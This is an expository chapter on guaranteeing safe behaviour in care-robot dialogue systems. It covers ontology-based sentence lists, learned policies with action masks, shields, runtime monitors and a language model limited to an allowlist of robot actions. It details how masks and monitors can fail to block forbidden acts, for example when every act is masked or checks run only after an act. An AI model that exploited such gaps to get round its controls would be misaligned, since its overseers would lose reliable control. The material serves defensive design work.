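CARESSES, a joint European and Japanese project, built software to let Pepper, a humanoid robot about four feet tall, take the user's culture into account in conversation without a human operator. *Knowledge Triggering, Extraction and Storage via Human-Robot Verbal Interaction* (Grassi, Recchiuto and Sgorbissa, 2021) describes the project's three-layer OWL 2 ontology.

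The top layer contains general concepts, such as Beverage, Tea and Coffee, which are the same for every culture. For each culture, the middle layer holds sentence fragments that the experts wrote about each concept, and their estimate of how likely someone from that culture is to like it. For an English user, the initial estimate is higher for tea than for coffee. The bottom layer stores information about one person. If Mrs Smith tells the robot that she loves tea more than most English people do, the robot records this there and uses it instead of the initial estimate.

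A program turns this ontology into a "dialogue tree", in which every concept becomes a topic of conversation. Green tea is below tea because it is a kind of tea, and tea with milk is nearby because another relation in the ontology links the two. When the user speaks, the dialogue manager checks whether her words match a topic in the tree. If they do, it jumps to that topic; otherwise it stays with the current one or moves along a branch, preferring topics she will probably like. On each topic the robot can ask a question, make a remark, suggest an activity or invite her to say more.

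The version that Grassi and colleagues tested had about 3,000 topics and more than 20,000 sentences. No one typed all of these out. An expert writes a pattern such as "Do you like [name]?" for coffee, and the program also produces the same question for espresso, because espresso is a subclass of coffee. Grassi, Recchiuto and Sgorbissa (2022), in *Knowledge-Grounded Dialogue Flow Management for Social Robots and Conversational Agents*, give the arithmetic. If each concept had *B* concepts below it and a pattern sat *H* levels above the bottom of the tree, it would produce

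1 + B + B² + … + Bᴴ

sentences. Their real tree is far from full, and had 2,470 topics and 24,033 sentences. A pattern at the very top could still produce up to 2,470 of them. Such a pattern has to be bland. "I love talking about [name] with you" works nearly everywhere, but "I like eating [name]" does not.

People wrote the patterns, and a program produced most of the final sentences by inheritance. The list is still finite, and someone could read all 24,033 sentences in about 67 hours, at ten seconds each. But the robot also puts random openings ("You know...") in front of its sentences and can join one sentence to another. There are about 578 million ordered pairs of sentences, which is more than anyone will read.

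Grassi and colleagues considered letting a model generate the sentences but decided against it in the 2022 paper, because models trained on human conversations can pick up toxic or biased language and filters for such language work poorly across cultures that disagree about what is offensive. They wanted more control over what a robot says to frail people. The group's later paper, *Enhancing LLM-Based Human-Robot Interaction with Nuances for Diversity Awareness* (Grassi, Recchiuto and Sgorbissa, 2024), presents a version in which a language model does write the sentences, while the ontology still guides the topics.

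### The care-home trial

The older version, which used prepared sentences, is the one that went into care homes. In *The CARESSES study protocol*, Papadopoulos, Hill and colleagues (2020) planned a trial with 45 residents, 15 each from English, Indian and Japanese backgrounds. They said in advance that this was too few for firm conclusions. Residents had to be at least 65, in sufficient physical health and without serious cognitive impairment.

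Recruitment was hard. In *The CARESSES Randomised Controlled Trial* (Papadopoulos, Castro and colleagues, 2021), staff in nine homes nominated 134 residents, of whom 45 eventually agreed to take part and 33 completed the trial, only three of them Japanese. The team randomly assigned residents to three groups. One group had the full robot, another had a limited version that started with no information about the resident's culture and used a smaller, generic ontology, and the third received usual care without a robot.

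Residents with a robot had it for six sessions of up to three hours over two weeks. The first was for training. In the others, they could use it alone in their rooms while a researcher and a technician watched and listened from outside. The team measured wellbeing and loneliness with standard questionnaires before and after.

| Group | Residents | Emotional wellbeing (0–100, higher is better) | Loneliness (8–32, lower is better) |
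|---|---|---|---|
| Full robot | 12 | 83.0 → 89.3 | 14.9 → 14.3 |
| Limited robot | 11 | 74.2 → 74.9 | 18.8 → 17.2 |
| No robot | 10 | 82.8 → 67.6 | 15.7 → 16.5 |

Papadopoulos and colleagues found a statistically significant difference in emotional wellbeing between the full-robot group and the group without a robot (p = 0.019), and also when they combined both robot groups and compared them with the group without a robot (p = 0.031). The differences in loneliness and physical health were not significant. The difference in overall mental-health score narrowly missed significance.

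These results are weak evidence that the robot helped. The two significant results come from 24 comparisons, and both concern the same measure in overlapping groups. If there were no real effect, about one in 24 independent comparisons would be expected to reach significance by chance. The gap also comes mostly from the ten residents without a robot, whose score fell by 15 points. Papadopoulos and colleagues mention that some of them may have been disappointed to see a neighbour get one. Among residents with the limited robot, the score for how far emotional problems restricted their daily activities became significantly worse. The reported comparisons between the full and the limited robot did not reach significance, so the trial doesn't establish that the cultural layer of the ontology made a difference.

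The robots in the trial did not remind people to take medicine. Papadopoulos and colleagues write that such reminders might have been useful, but the team left them out because of ethical concerns. Leaving out a function is about the surest way to exclude a behaviour. If the robot has no function for medicine reminders, an incorrect medication record cannot trigger one at the wrong time.

The trial provides little evidence about rare mistakes, because 23 residents had the robot for up to 18 hours each, or at most 414 hours in total. But the team did record one mistake in detail during that time.

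### The widower who wanted to talk about his wife

On 18 July 2019 a care-home resident told his Pepper robot that he wanted to talk about his wife. The robot offered to show him what it could do on its tablet. He said no, he wanted to talk about his wife, who was only 71 when she died. The robot replied "I see, very interesting" and then said that the English had traditionally been Protestants or Catholics. When he tried once more, the robot said it would ask him a question.

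Grassi and colleagues open their 2021 paper with this exchange, which they call "very frustrating". They attribute it to a bug that prevented the robot from interpreting what he wanted. The ontology did contain his wife as a topic, and the team fixed the bug immediately after the session. They probably found it so fast partly because people were listening outside the door, which would not happen with an ordinary user at home.

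The next day went better. The man said he would be glad to talk about his wife and children. The robot asked him to confirm, because the designers had marked this as a sensitive topic, and then invited him to tell it more. In the long conversation that followed, he shared memories of his wife. But the robot said that she "must be a very nice person", in the present tense, although he had told it the day before that she was dead. He answered "Yes..." and went on talking.

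Every sentence the robot said on both days came from the prepared material, so a guarantee that it would never say anything outside its list would have held. The remark about English religious history was a bad reply only because of what the man had just said. It is inoffensive on its own, and a reviewer checking the list would have had no reason to remove it.

A list of approved sentences can therefore exclude only what is wrong to say at any time. To exclude what happened to the widower, the designers would need to ban combinations of what the robot hears and what it answers. A rule could ban some of these. For example, the program could allow only a few expressions of sympathy whenever the transcript contains "died", which would make a remark about religion impossible. But the rule would not apply if a man said "I lost her in March" or if the recogniser turned "died" into "tied", and it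 would make the robot offer condolences to someone whose hearing-aid battery had died. A learned classifier would recognise more ways of talking about a death, but the exclusion would then depend on the classifier, so failures would be rare rather than impossible.

The bug occurred in a project with more expert attention per user than any commercial robot is likely to get. It let the robot choose badly from its list of sentences but not say anything outside the list, because the list did not depend on the faulty part. This is a good reason for designers to put a ban in a part of the system that still works when others fail.

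### Adding topics during a conversation

Grassi and colleagues instead asked what would have happened in this exchange if no one had thought to put "wife" into the ontology. Experts cannot foresee everything an older person might want to talk about, so the researchers developed a way for the user to add topics while talking to the robot.

When the user's sentence matches no existing topic, the program sends it to two online language services from Google. One, trained on example answers, picks out a phrase that might be a new concept. The other finds the nouns in the sentence and labels them as people, places and so on. The phrase must include one of those nouns, which keeps out stray adjectives, and people take priority over places. The robot then asks whether the user wants to add the concept.

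Next, the robot has to find out where the concept belongs in the ontology. In the simplest method, it works down the tree with yes-or-no questions, such as whether espresso is a type of beverage and then whether it is a type of coffee. In another, it asks the user to define the concept in one word and looks for that word in the ontology. If the user answers "juice" and that is missing too, the robot asks what juice is and can then add both concepts. Finally, it asks the user for a sentence about the new concept, which it stores and may use later.

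To test the extraction, the team collected spoken answers to questions about childhood, food, manners and beliefs from 30 online workers. They used 20 people's answers for training and split the other ten people's answers into 458 pieces for testing. In 82% of the cases where the program picked something out, its selection included a concept that a human reader had also marked. It missed 37% of the pieces in which the reader had marked something. Grassi and colleagues are not very concerned about the misses, because users don't notice when the robot fails to ask a question.

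For 20 common nouns that the Google service could not classify, the yes-or-no method needed more than ten questions on average to find the right place in the ontology, and asking for definitions reduced this to 6.4. For 20 nouns with a clear label such as "person", starting from the label reduced the average from 7.5 questions to 4.7. Researchers and a professional translator gave the answers. No older people took part, and many would probably not enjoy answering ten questions such as whether a story is a type of object.

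The method affects the guarantee more than the conversation, because the designers no longer have a closed list of sentences once users can add their own. Grassi and colleagues require a moderator to approve a user's sentence before other people hear it, but the robot can use it with the same person without that approval. Such a sentence might be true but unwelcome. In one test, when asked for a sentence about "disease", the translator produced "Infectious diseases can sometimes be deadly", which few people want to hear from a companion.

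Suppose the woman with the blood pressure pills has this robot. She mentions her pills, the robot finds no such topic, and she agrees to add it. When it asks for a sentence about the pills, she says, "Half is plenty when I'm dizzy." A week later she feels dizzy again and mentions her pills, and the robot repeats that sentence to her. It has given dose advice that no expert wrote, without using a language model, so the design no longer excludes such advice for this user. The log records a friendly remark about a topic she likes.

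A new concept can cause trouble even if no one adds a new sentence, because it inherits sentence patterns from the class above it. If a user's answers classify cough syrup as a beverage, they add a subclass axiom to the running OWL ontology, and the robot can then apply to cough syrup any pattern the experts wrote for drinks. A pattern like "I could drink [name] all day" would suit lemonade but not cough syrup.

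Designers could keep much of the benefit with less risk. They could close the branches about health and medicine to additions, and have a moderator approve each added sentence before the robot uses it, even with the person who supplied it. Or they could let users add topics but not sentences, and have the robot respond to a new topic with a few neutral patterns that are safe for almost any topic. The widower's long conversation came mainly from one such pattern, which invited him to tell the robot more about his wife if he liked.

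## Learned policies behind a hard mask

In VOnDA and CARESSES, developers had to foresee what users might say and specify how the robot should respond. With a learned dialogue policy, engineers still list the possible dialogue acts, but training on data determines when the robot uses each one. The trained network can fail in ways nobody foresaw, so engineers can apply an action mask to its output to block forbidden acts.

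*Hybrid Code Networks* (Williams, Asadi and Zweig, 2017) describes this arrangement in text-based systems for finding restaurants, solving account problems and dialling colleagues, none of them built for care. A neural network reads the conversation turn by turn, keeps a running memory of it and scores every act on a fixed list. Hand-written code keeps a separate record of the names and values the user has mentioned, computes the mask and fills the gaps in prewritten sentences. A care robot with a short list of acts could use the same design.

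### Learning by imitation and by reward

To train a policy by imitation, people label each turn of example conversations with the act the system should have chosen. Training then gradually adjusts the network's parameters to make the labelled acts more probable. For a care robot, a nurse could do the labelling.

Training by reward doesn't need a label for every turn. The policy tries out acts, and a program scores the whole conversation afterwards. In the phone-dialling task, Williams and colleagues gave 1 point for success and 0 for failure, and took off 5% for every turn after the first. A success in five turns was therefore worth 0.95⁴ ≈ 0.81, and one in ten turns 0.95⁹ ≈ 0.63. After each conversation, the procedure changed the parameters *w* as follows:

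w ← w + α (G − b) Σₜ ∇ log π(aₜ | hₜ; w)

Here π(aₜ | hₜ; w) is the probability that the policy gave to the act it took at turn *t*, given the conversation so far, hₜ. ∇ log π is the direction in which changing *w* makes this act more probable. *G* is the value of the conversation, *b* is its recent average, and α sets the size of the step. The update makes every act in a conversation more probable if the conversation went better than average, and less probable if it went worse.

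This kind of training poses two problems in care. The policy learns whatever is rewarded, so a robot rewarded each time the dispenser logs a pill might learn to nag. The robot also has to try an act before it can learn that the act is bad, which is unacceptable when the act is giving dose advice to an 80-year-old. Williams and colleagues used a simulated user for this part of their work.

Designers wanted learned policies because hand-written rules often cope badly with what people say. Williams and colleagues used logs from their company's customer support system, which ran on rules written by support professionals. The rules handled 64.9% of test conversations about forgotten passwords correctly from start to finish, and 42.1% of those about inaccessible accounts. Once trained on about 30 labelled conversations, the network more often went longer than the rules before its first wrong action.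 The people labelling the data had settled doubtful cases in favour of the rules, so the comparison, if anything, favoured the rules.

On a public collection of restaurant conversations, the networks chose the right reply in 53 to 56% of turns, compared with 33% for simple rules. But they got every reply right in fewer than 2% of conversations, partly because the test conversations followed a different policy from the training ones. A learned policy that makes this many mistakes needs a separate safeguard if some of its possible mistakes are dangerous.

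### When common cases swamp rare ones

Kiefer and colleagues, who built VOnDA, object to learned policies because common cases in the training data outweigh rare ones. In care, the rare cases are often the important ones. If one labelled turn in 1,000 concerns chest pain, a policy that gets every such turn wrong can still be right 99.9% of the time, and training that optimises average accuracy gives those turns little weight.

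*Hybrid Code Networks*, published two years before the VOnDA paper, offers a partial answer. When a developer spots a mistake, they write a short conversation with the correct act and add it to the labelled set. After each reward-based update, the program checks whether the network still reproduces all the labelled conversations and, if not, retrains it on them until it does. The network therefore still reproduces a single labelled conversation about chest pain after training on thousands of routine breakfast conversations. The method also needs less data than earlier networks did. On the restaurant conversations, Williams and colleagues matched the previous results with 200 training conversations instead of 1,618.

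A network that reproduces one conversation about chest pain may still fail when someone says, "It's like an elephant sitting on me." Training on that conversation makes the right act more probable in similar ones, but how similar they must be depends on the network. A rule can guarantee the right act when the record shows chest pain, because the code can mask every act except CallNurse.

### Why a network alone excludes nothing

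The network's output is a score for each act, which can be any number. A function called softmax usually turns the scores *z* into probabilities:

pₐ = exp(zₐ) / Σ_b exp(z_b)

Softmax gives every act a probability above zero, because the exponential of any finite number is positive. *From Softmax to Sparsemax* (2016) treats this as a limitation and proposes sparsemax, which can give exact zeros. But the network's scores still determine which acts get zero, so a badly trained network could give CallNurse a probability of zero.

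Suppose the woman with the blood pressure pills asks about her dose, and a badly trained network scores the robot's four acts like this:

| Act | Score | Probability before masking | Probability with AdviseDose masked |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdviseDose | 3.0 | 0.79 | 0 |
| Remind | 1.0 | 0.11 | 0.51 |
| CallNurse | 0.5 | 0.06 | 0.31 |
| AskWellbeing | 0 | 0.04 | 0.19 |

More training could lower the score for AdviseDose. At a score of −10, its probability would be about 1 in 118,000. If the robot chose its acts at random according to these probabilities at each of its 16,425 contacts a year, there would still be a 13% chance that it gave dose advice at least once that year. A robot that always takes the most probable act would avoid giving dose advice here, but only while the network scores another act higher.

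The mask *m* has a 1 for each permitted act and a 0 for each forbidden one. The program in *Hybrid Code Networks* multiplies each probability by its mask entry and divides by the new total, so that the results add up to 1 again:

p′ₐ = mₐpₐ / Σ_b m_b p_b

In the example, the three permitted acts have a total probability of 0.21 before masking. Dividing each of their probabilities by this total gives their values in the last column, which add up to 1.01 because of rounding. AdviseDose gets zero because the mask multiplies its probability by zero. If its score were 30 instead of 3, the last column would be the same.

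Each entry in the mask comes from a guard condition, a test that the recorded state must pass before an act is allowed. Williams and colleagues wrote these conditions as simple if-then rules, such as offering a restaurant only after the database has returned results. A care robot could get its mask from the ontology instead. The program would enter a 1 for an act only if the reasoner derives that it is an AdmissibleAct, so Remind would get a 1 only while the dose is due.

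### Where the zero can fail

A small change to the formula can leave a forbidden act possible. Pichl, Marek and colleagues (2020), in *Alquist 2.0*, adapted the design for a chatbot whose topics form an ontology. By their description, the program multiplies the scores by the mask before applying softmax. In the example, this would change the score of the forbidden act, AdviseDose, from 3.0 to 0. Since exp(0) = 1, AdviseDose would keep a probability of 0.16, the same as the permitted AskWellbeing.

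Alquist takes the most probable act, which here would be Remind. But if the permitted acts all had negative scores, the forbidden act would rank first with its score of 0. The code may differ from the description. The mask in Alquist only keeps replies in a sensible order, so a failure would produce an odd remark, but in a care robot the same error could let the robot give dose advice despite the ban.

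Another common method replaces the scores of forbidden acts with a very large negative number before softmax. Huang and Ontañón (2020), in *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms*, give −100,000,000 as an example and call the resulting probability "virtually zero". On an ordinary computer, that probability rounds to exactly zero as long as at least one act is permitted.

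If the mask forbids all four acts, this method gives them equal scores, which softmax turns into probabilities of 0.25 each. The robot then has a one in four chance of giving forbidden dose advice. With the multiplication method, the program divides zero by zero, and many programs continue with the special value "not a number". If all four values are "not a number", NumPy, a widely used numerical library, selects the first entry as the largest, which is AdviseDose in the table above.

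A mask can easily forbid everything. With the double test on the ontology, a single contradiction in the axioms makes the robot refuse every act, and so does a reasoner that runs out of time. The multiplication method can fail even when some acts are permitted. If the network gave AdviseDose a score of 1,000, the computer would round the other three probabilities to zero, and masking AdviseDose would again give zero divided by zero.

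The program should therefore check that at least one act remains, and otherwise use a fixed fallback, such as saying that something has gone wrong and calling a nurse. It should also check that the chosen act is in the admissible set just before carrying it out. This check doesn't use the network's scores, so it still works if they are nonsensical.

### Training with the mask on

Engineers can penalise forbidden acts during training instead of masking them, and hope that the network learns to avoid them. Huang and Ontañón compared the two methods in a simple strategy game. On the largest map, agents trained with penalties averaged at most 1 point per game, while those trained with a partial mask averaged 40.

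When agents that had trained with the mask then played without it, their average score on the largest map fell to 17 points, and they tried to command invalid units about 150 times per game, in games of at most 200 steps. The mask had blocked these choices during training, so the agents had never learned to avoid them. A care team therefore can't train a robot with a mask and remove the mask once the robot behaves well.

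A mask can also help with part of the problem that Kiefer and colleagues raised. Suppose a robot may use the act AskAboutFall only after a sensor has detected a fall. On ordinary days the act is invalid, and training without a mask repeatedly lowers its score. Because the same parameters produce the scores in every situation, the act's score for the moment after a fall drops too, before the robot has encountered one.

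Zabounidis, Siegelmann and colleagues (2026), in *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms*, prove a limit for this effect. If there are *n* acts and *K* is the total downward push during training, the probability of the act when it first becomes valid is at most

e⁻ᴷ / n.

With four acts and *K* = 5, that is 0.17%. The proof assumes a simplified network that represents the new situation much as it represents the old ones, and Zabounidis and colleagues found such similarity in deep networks that play games. With a mask, invalid acts don't affect training, so this effect disappears. The network still needs examples of falls to learn what to do after one.

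Zabounidis and colleagues also trained networks to predict which acts are valid, for use where no exact mask is available. In one comparison, replacing the exact mask with the prediction lowered the score only from 43.9 to 43.2, which is a good result for a game. In a care robot, the same replacement would make the mask another learned component, which could at best make dose advice rare rather than impossible.

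### Shields for sequences of acts

Some rules concern the order and timing of several acts. Suppose the robot must remind the woman of her evening pill before nine o'clock if it is due, and must never stop partway through a story. At 8:50 neither rule forbids starting a story that could last 20 minutes, so a mask that checks only the present moment permits it. If the pill is due and the story runs past nine, the robot has to break one of the rules.

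A shield is a mask that looks ahead. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, compute shields from rules in linear temporal logic, which adds operators for time to ordinary logic. G *p* means that *p* holds at every step, X *p* that it holds at the next step, and F *p* that it holds at some step from now on. The first rule about the evening pill could be

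G ¬(nineOClock ∧ reminderOutstanding),

meaning that it is never nine o'clock with the reminder still outstanding.

A program combines the rules with a simplified model of the robot's surroundings and treats the result as a game in which the surroundings may make any move the model allows and the robot responds. The program first marks every situation in which a rule is broken. It then marks the situations from which the surroundings can force the robot into a marked one, and repeats this until it finds no more. The shield permits an act only if it leads to an unmarked situation whatever the surroundings do. In the example, it would block stories from about 8:40 until the robot has given the reminder.

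Alshiekh and colleagues illustrate this with a water tank that must stay below 100 litres. Its valve lets in up to two litres a second and, once open, must stay open for at least three seconds. The shield prevents the valve from opening above 93 litres, because at 94 the tank could reach 100 before the valve is allowed to close.

They also prove that a shield always leaves at least one act available if the robot can win the game from the start. If the rules conflict so badly that it can't, the program detects this before anyone uses the robot. In a driving simulation, a car without a shield was still hitting walls at the end of its training, while the shielded car never hit one. As with a simple mask, the shield has to stay on after training.

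Alshiekh and colleagues say the main downside is that "some approximate model of when which action is unsafe" must be available. They consider this unavoidable if the permitted acts depend on the surroundings. In the story example, the model contains the 20-minute limit. If the woman interrupts with questions and the story takes 35 minutes, the guarantee no longer applies.

Their construction also counts any departure from the model as a win for the robot, so after such a departure the shield may permit every act, including AdviseDose. A ban that should always hold therefore belongs in a separate mask that doesn't depend on the model.

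The need for a model still limits shields. Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, write that shielding methods typically assume knowledge of how the surroundings behave, a requirement "seldom met in practice". Their method works with ranges of probabilities, but guarantees only that a rule holds with a chosen probability. Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, offer software that supplies a shield as an action mask, but still call building a faithful model a "formidable challenge". Their shield permits acts whose estimated risk is below a threshold. If every act is above the threshold, it permits the least risky ones.

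Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) also show, in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, that under the usual shields that accept a small risk for each act, a policy can exceed the intended total risk by taking several slightly risky acts in a row. Only the older, strict shields can make a behaviour impossible. They ensure that a bad situation never occurs within the assumed model.

Strict shields work best for rules about the robot's own acts, such as "never give the woman two reminders in a row without asking how she is in between". The robot's software records exactly which acts it has carried out, and the shield's model can allow for her saying anything at any time. Rules about whether she has swallowed a pill or is asleep also need a model of her.

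### Monitors that watch the conversation

A runtime monitor also checks rules about sequences, but it doesn't look ahead and needs no model of the surroundings. It receives each event as it happens and reports whether the conversation so far breaks a rule. *RV4Chatbot* (Gatti, Mascardi and Ferrando, 2024) describes such a monitor for chatbots that use a learned classifier to recognise what a user wants and answer with replies prepared by a developer. In the general design, the chatbot sends the recognised request to the monitor, chooses an act, and sends the act to the monitor before carrying it out. If either breaks a rule, the chatbot explains the problem to the user and waits for the next message.

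Gatti and colleagues tested this with a chatbot that helps people lay out a simulated factory floor. One rule forbids placing an object where another already stands. The monitor has to keep a record of earlier messages to apply this rule, because "Add a robot in position (3, 5)" is allowed only if that position is empty. A second rule covers requests such as "on the left of Robot3", which make sense only if Robot3 is on the floor. The third requires the classifier's confidence to be above 60% for each message. A care robot could use a rule like the first to block a reminder for a dose already in the log.

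In a scripted conversation of 12 messages, the monitor added no noticeable delay. Gatti and colleagues also write that it "always works as expected", but they report detailed results only for speed. The test therefore shows that such checks are fast enough for conversation, but it provides little evidence of how well they would work over months of unscripted talk.

Gatti and colleagues built two versions of the monitor. The version for Dialogflow, Google's chatbot platform, checks an act before the chatbot carries it out. The version for Rasa, an open-source platform, can only stop the chatbot immediately after a wrong act, which they accepted because it made the monitor much easier to install. The delay matters more for a care robot than on a simulated factory floor, where someone can remove a misplaced table, because the robot can't take back advice that the woman has already heard.

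Ferrando (2026), in *One Monitor Does Not Fit All*, gives conditions under which a monitor prevents a forbidden effect:

- Every effect passes through a point where the program can hold it back.
- The program handles one decision and its effect at a time, so the monitor checks each act against what has actually happened.
- The monitor gives its verdict before the act and rejects every act that would break the rule.
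- A rejection or a failure of the monitor stops the act.

The proof starts at the beginning of the conversation, when the rule holds because nothing has happened yet. A blocked act changes nothing, and the program releases an act only if the rule will still hold afterwards. The rule therefore holds after every act, however long the conversation lasts.

Ferrando also warns against confusing attempts with effects. Suppose the policy selects AdviseDose and the monitor blocks it. If the monitor's rule is "no attempt at dose advice", the blocked attempt still counts as a permanent violation, and a program that blocks every act after a violation would block a call to the nurse an hour later. The monitor should check whether the current act is permitted, given what the robot has done, and log the blocked attempt for the engineers.

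The monitor also needs enough information to tell permitted situations from forbidden ones. If the software sends it only "pill taken", without identifying the morning or evening pill, no rule can correctly decide whether an evening reminder is due. Ferrando proves that the monitor can give exact answers only if any two histories it cannot distinguish require the same answer.

### What the guarantee covers

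A correct mask prevents the robot from selecting any act whose entry is zero in the recorded state. Engineers can set the entry for AdviseDose to zero in every state, so that ban holds even if the robot has misheard the woman or has the wrong medication record. The entry for Remind depends on the record, so a wrong record can permit a second reminder after she has taken her pill.

The guarantee covers the choice of act but not the act's details, which may need their own check. *MENTOR* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) adds such a check to a shield for language models that carry out office tasks. In its travel example, the rules about the order of actions permit a flight booking once the model has checked the distance, but a separate rule blocks business class unless there is an urgent reason and no economy seat. A care robot needs the same kind of check on the details of a permitted Remind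 act.

Timing is a further limit on the mask. According to *Prior Lessons of Incremental Dialogue and Robot Action Management* (Kennington, Lison and Schlangen, 2025), a robot's dialogue manager has to decide when to act as well as what to do, and speech recognisers sometimes revise a word after the robot has begun to respond. A medication reminder may be permitted when the robot starts the sentence and forbidden two seconds later, when the recogniser corrects "I haven't taken it" to "I have taken it". The program therefore has to recheck the guard conditions whenever the record changes, and stop the robot mid-sentence if the act is no longer allowed.

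## A language model choosing from a fixed list of robot actions

A general language model can often choose robot actions without the job-specific training that a masked policy needs. Engineers describe a few actions to the model in words, and it responds to a request by naming one of them in a fixed format, such as "navigate: bathroom". Ordinary code then carries out or rejects the command. Programmers call this tool calling, and each action is a tool.

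Liu, Vu and Liu (2026), in *Multimodal-Language-Model-Driven Interaction and Companionship for Service Robots in Elderly-Care Facilities*, describe a robot that they built this way at National Cheng Kung University in Taiwan. It is a low wheeled platform with a laser scanner, a loudspeaker and a camera on a motorised mount that turns to keep the user in view. OpenAI's GPT-4o Realtime, a general model that takes in speech and produces speech, does the listening and the talking. It can also choose from five actions:

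- follow the user
- navigate to a named zone
- alert the staff
- retrieve an item
- stop

The team labelled the seven zones in advance on a map of the building: the bathroom, the resident's room, the nurse station, the medication room, the activity room, the rehabilitation room and the charging station. Each has one fixed position, so "bathroom" always gives the robot the same destination.

The robot's action list and map serve as its ontology, although it uses neither OWL nor a reasoner, because they define what the robot can do and where it can go. They also work as an allowlist, since the robot rejects any action or zone not in them.

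### How the code limits the model

The system prompt lists the actions and zones and tells the model to choose exactly one valid action. No prompt can rule out other outputs by itself, so the robot's software enforces the limit after the model answers. Each of the five actions corresponds to one function in the software, and the robot accepts a navigate command only if the destination is on the map. If the model outputs "navigate: car park", the check blocks the command and the robot asks the user what she meant. If the model invents a sixth action, such as "adjust dispenser", the robot has no function to run.

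As long as ordinary code makes these comparisons and the model has no other route to the motors, the result is the same whatever the model's parameters, even if engineers switch to another supplier's model. *A Modern System Recipe for Situated Embodied Human–Robot Conversation* (Lee, Gillet and colleagues, 2026) describes a small social robot with five tools for directing its gaze and requesting camera images. The researchers kept the tools the same and ran the robot with a speech model from OpenAI and with one from Google. The robot's choices matched human judgement 72% of the time with OpenAI's model and 77% with Google's.

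Newer models also choose better. On one test of calling functions from speech, OpenAI's December 2024 model scored 49.7%, according to Neowin's *OpenAI unveils gpt-realtime, its most advanced and cheaper Speech-to-Speech model*, and its successor scored 66.5%, according to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-realtime*. This progress makes a robot more likely to pick the right action from its list, but does not change which actions are on the list.

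The Cheng Kung robot also blocks valid actions that are unsuitable at that moment. Liu and colleagues give the example of navigating during an emergency. To apply this rule, the software has to detect the emergency, and for falls it relies on a second learned model, a vision-language model that answers written questions about images. This model receives camera images with a prompt about falls and abnormal postures, and the result is 1 or 0. If it is 1, the software interrupts whatever the robot is doing and declares an emergency.

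Because the fall detector runs separately, it keeps working while the language model is talking. But as Liu and colleagues describe it, the alert still goes through the language model. The software sends the model a notice of the fall, and a rule in the prompt instructs the model to alert the staff immediately. Connecting the fall detector directly to the alert function would avoid relying on the model to follow that rule. The detector could still miss a fall. Liu and colleagues demonstrate it but do not report how often it misses falls or raises false alarms.

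After a fall, the emergency rule blocks the action "navigate" but not "retrieve", so the robot can still drive away from the user if she asks it to fetch something. If the designers want the robot to stay beside someone who has fallen, the rule has to cover every action that moves it.

### Ninety spoken requests

Liu and colleagues gave the robot each of nine instructions ten times in a simulated care facility. They compared it with a keyword-based program, taken from a published system for controlling mobile robots by voice. A trial counted as a success only if the robot chose the right action, called it correctly and physically carried it out.

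| What the user said | Expected action | Language model | Keywords |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Take me to the restroom." | navigate | 10/10 | 10/10 |
| "Take me to exercise." | navigate | 9/10 | 10/10 |
| "Can you stay with me for a while?" | follow | 10/10 | 10/10 |
| "I feel dizzy." | alert | 9/10 | 0/10 |
| "I'm thirsty." | retrieve | 9/10 | 0/10 |
| "My leg hurts." | alert | 10/10 | 0/10 |
| Asked for the restroom, then for the nurse station instead | navigate, then change destination | 9/10 | 8/10 |
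| "I feel dizzy", then asked for heart medicine | alert, then retrieve | 8/10 | 0/10 |
| Asked to go to exercise, then to stop because of tiredness | navigate, then stop | 10/10 | 6/10 |
| Total | | 84/90 | 44/90 |

The language model's whole advantage comes from indirect requests and changes of plan. On the three direct commands, the keyword program was slightly better, with 30 successes to 29. But it never succeeded on "I feel dizzy" or "My leg hurts". This is the strongest argument for using a language model in care, where a person who feels unwell may not think to say "call the nurse". A programmer could quickly add the keyword "dizzy" so that the robot alerts the staff whenever it recognises the word, but the robot would still miss a person who says that the room is spinning.

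The results are less informative about how reliable the robot is. In one trial out of ten, "I feel dizzy" did not lead to a successful alert. Liu and colleagues attribute the language model's few errors to ambiguous wording, which led it to choose plausible actions that didn't fit the care protocol. Even the perfect score for "My leg hurts" is weak evidence of reliability, because a robot that failed 26% of the time would still get ten out of ten about one time in twenty.

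A list of permitted actions can't make the model choose "alert" when it should. Speech models seem prone to such omissions. The models that Lee and colleagues tested requested a camera image in only about 60% of the turns where human annotators thought the robot needed one, although the annotators agreed with every request the models did make. The study was small, with 24 videos and two annotators, who agreed with each other only moderately about what the robot should do. Still, it gives designers a reason not to leave safety checks to the model. For example, a model with a tool for looking up whether a pill has been taken may not use it, so the surrounding code should do the lookup every time.

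Liu and colleagues also asked ten people to try the robot and rate it. The version with the language model scored highest on all five measures, including perceived safety and trust, but the participants were aged 20 to 30. Qiu and colleagues found that studies of care robots often recruit people who only approximate the intended users, such as young adults in a study of physical care. Liu and colleagues plan a trial in a care centre.

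### A dizzy user asks for heart medicine

In one of the two-part tests, the user said "I feel dizzy" and then "And please fetch my heart medicine." The robot was expected to alert a nurse and then fetch the medicine from the medication room. It did both in eight of ten trials.

Retrieving is on the list of actions and the medication room is on the map, so the command passes both checks. Neither the list nor the map contains the facts needed to tell whether the command is safe. Many heart medicines lower blood pressure, which can make people dizzy. A second pill could make the user faint if she took one an hour ago, but she may need the medicine if she forgot it this morning.

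In Liu and colleagues' definition, the state from which the model chooses an action consists of what the user said, the robot's current mode and the map. All three can be the same in the two situations. Ferrando's proof about monitors applies here, because a check that receives the same information in both situations can't be right each time. A better language model wouldn't solve this either. It could ask her whether she has taken the pill, which would help, but the answer would depend on her memory.

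Such mistakes can be serious. In *Therapeutic Medication Errors in the Non-Healthcare Facility Setting Associated with Hospital Admission*, Nuguri, Kistamgari and colleagues (2026) analysed 115,071 medication errors that US poison centres recorded between 2000 and 2024 and that led to hospital admission. Most happened in private homes, though the data also include nursing homes. Drugs for the heart and circulation were the largest group, at 24.7%. In 13.9% of cases someone had taken or been given a medicine twice, and the rate of admissions was highest among people over 69. Low blood pressure and a slow heartbeat were among the most common effects. *Experience and Reflection on the Treatment of Calcium Channel Blockers Poisoning* reports that an overdose of these common heart drugs can be fatal and that older patients tolerate it less well. Whether a robot fetched what the person asked for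 is therefore a poor measure of success, although these figures don't show how often a robot would cause such an error.

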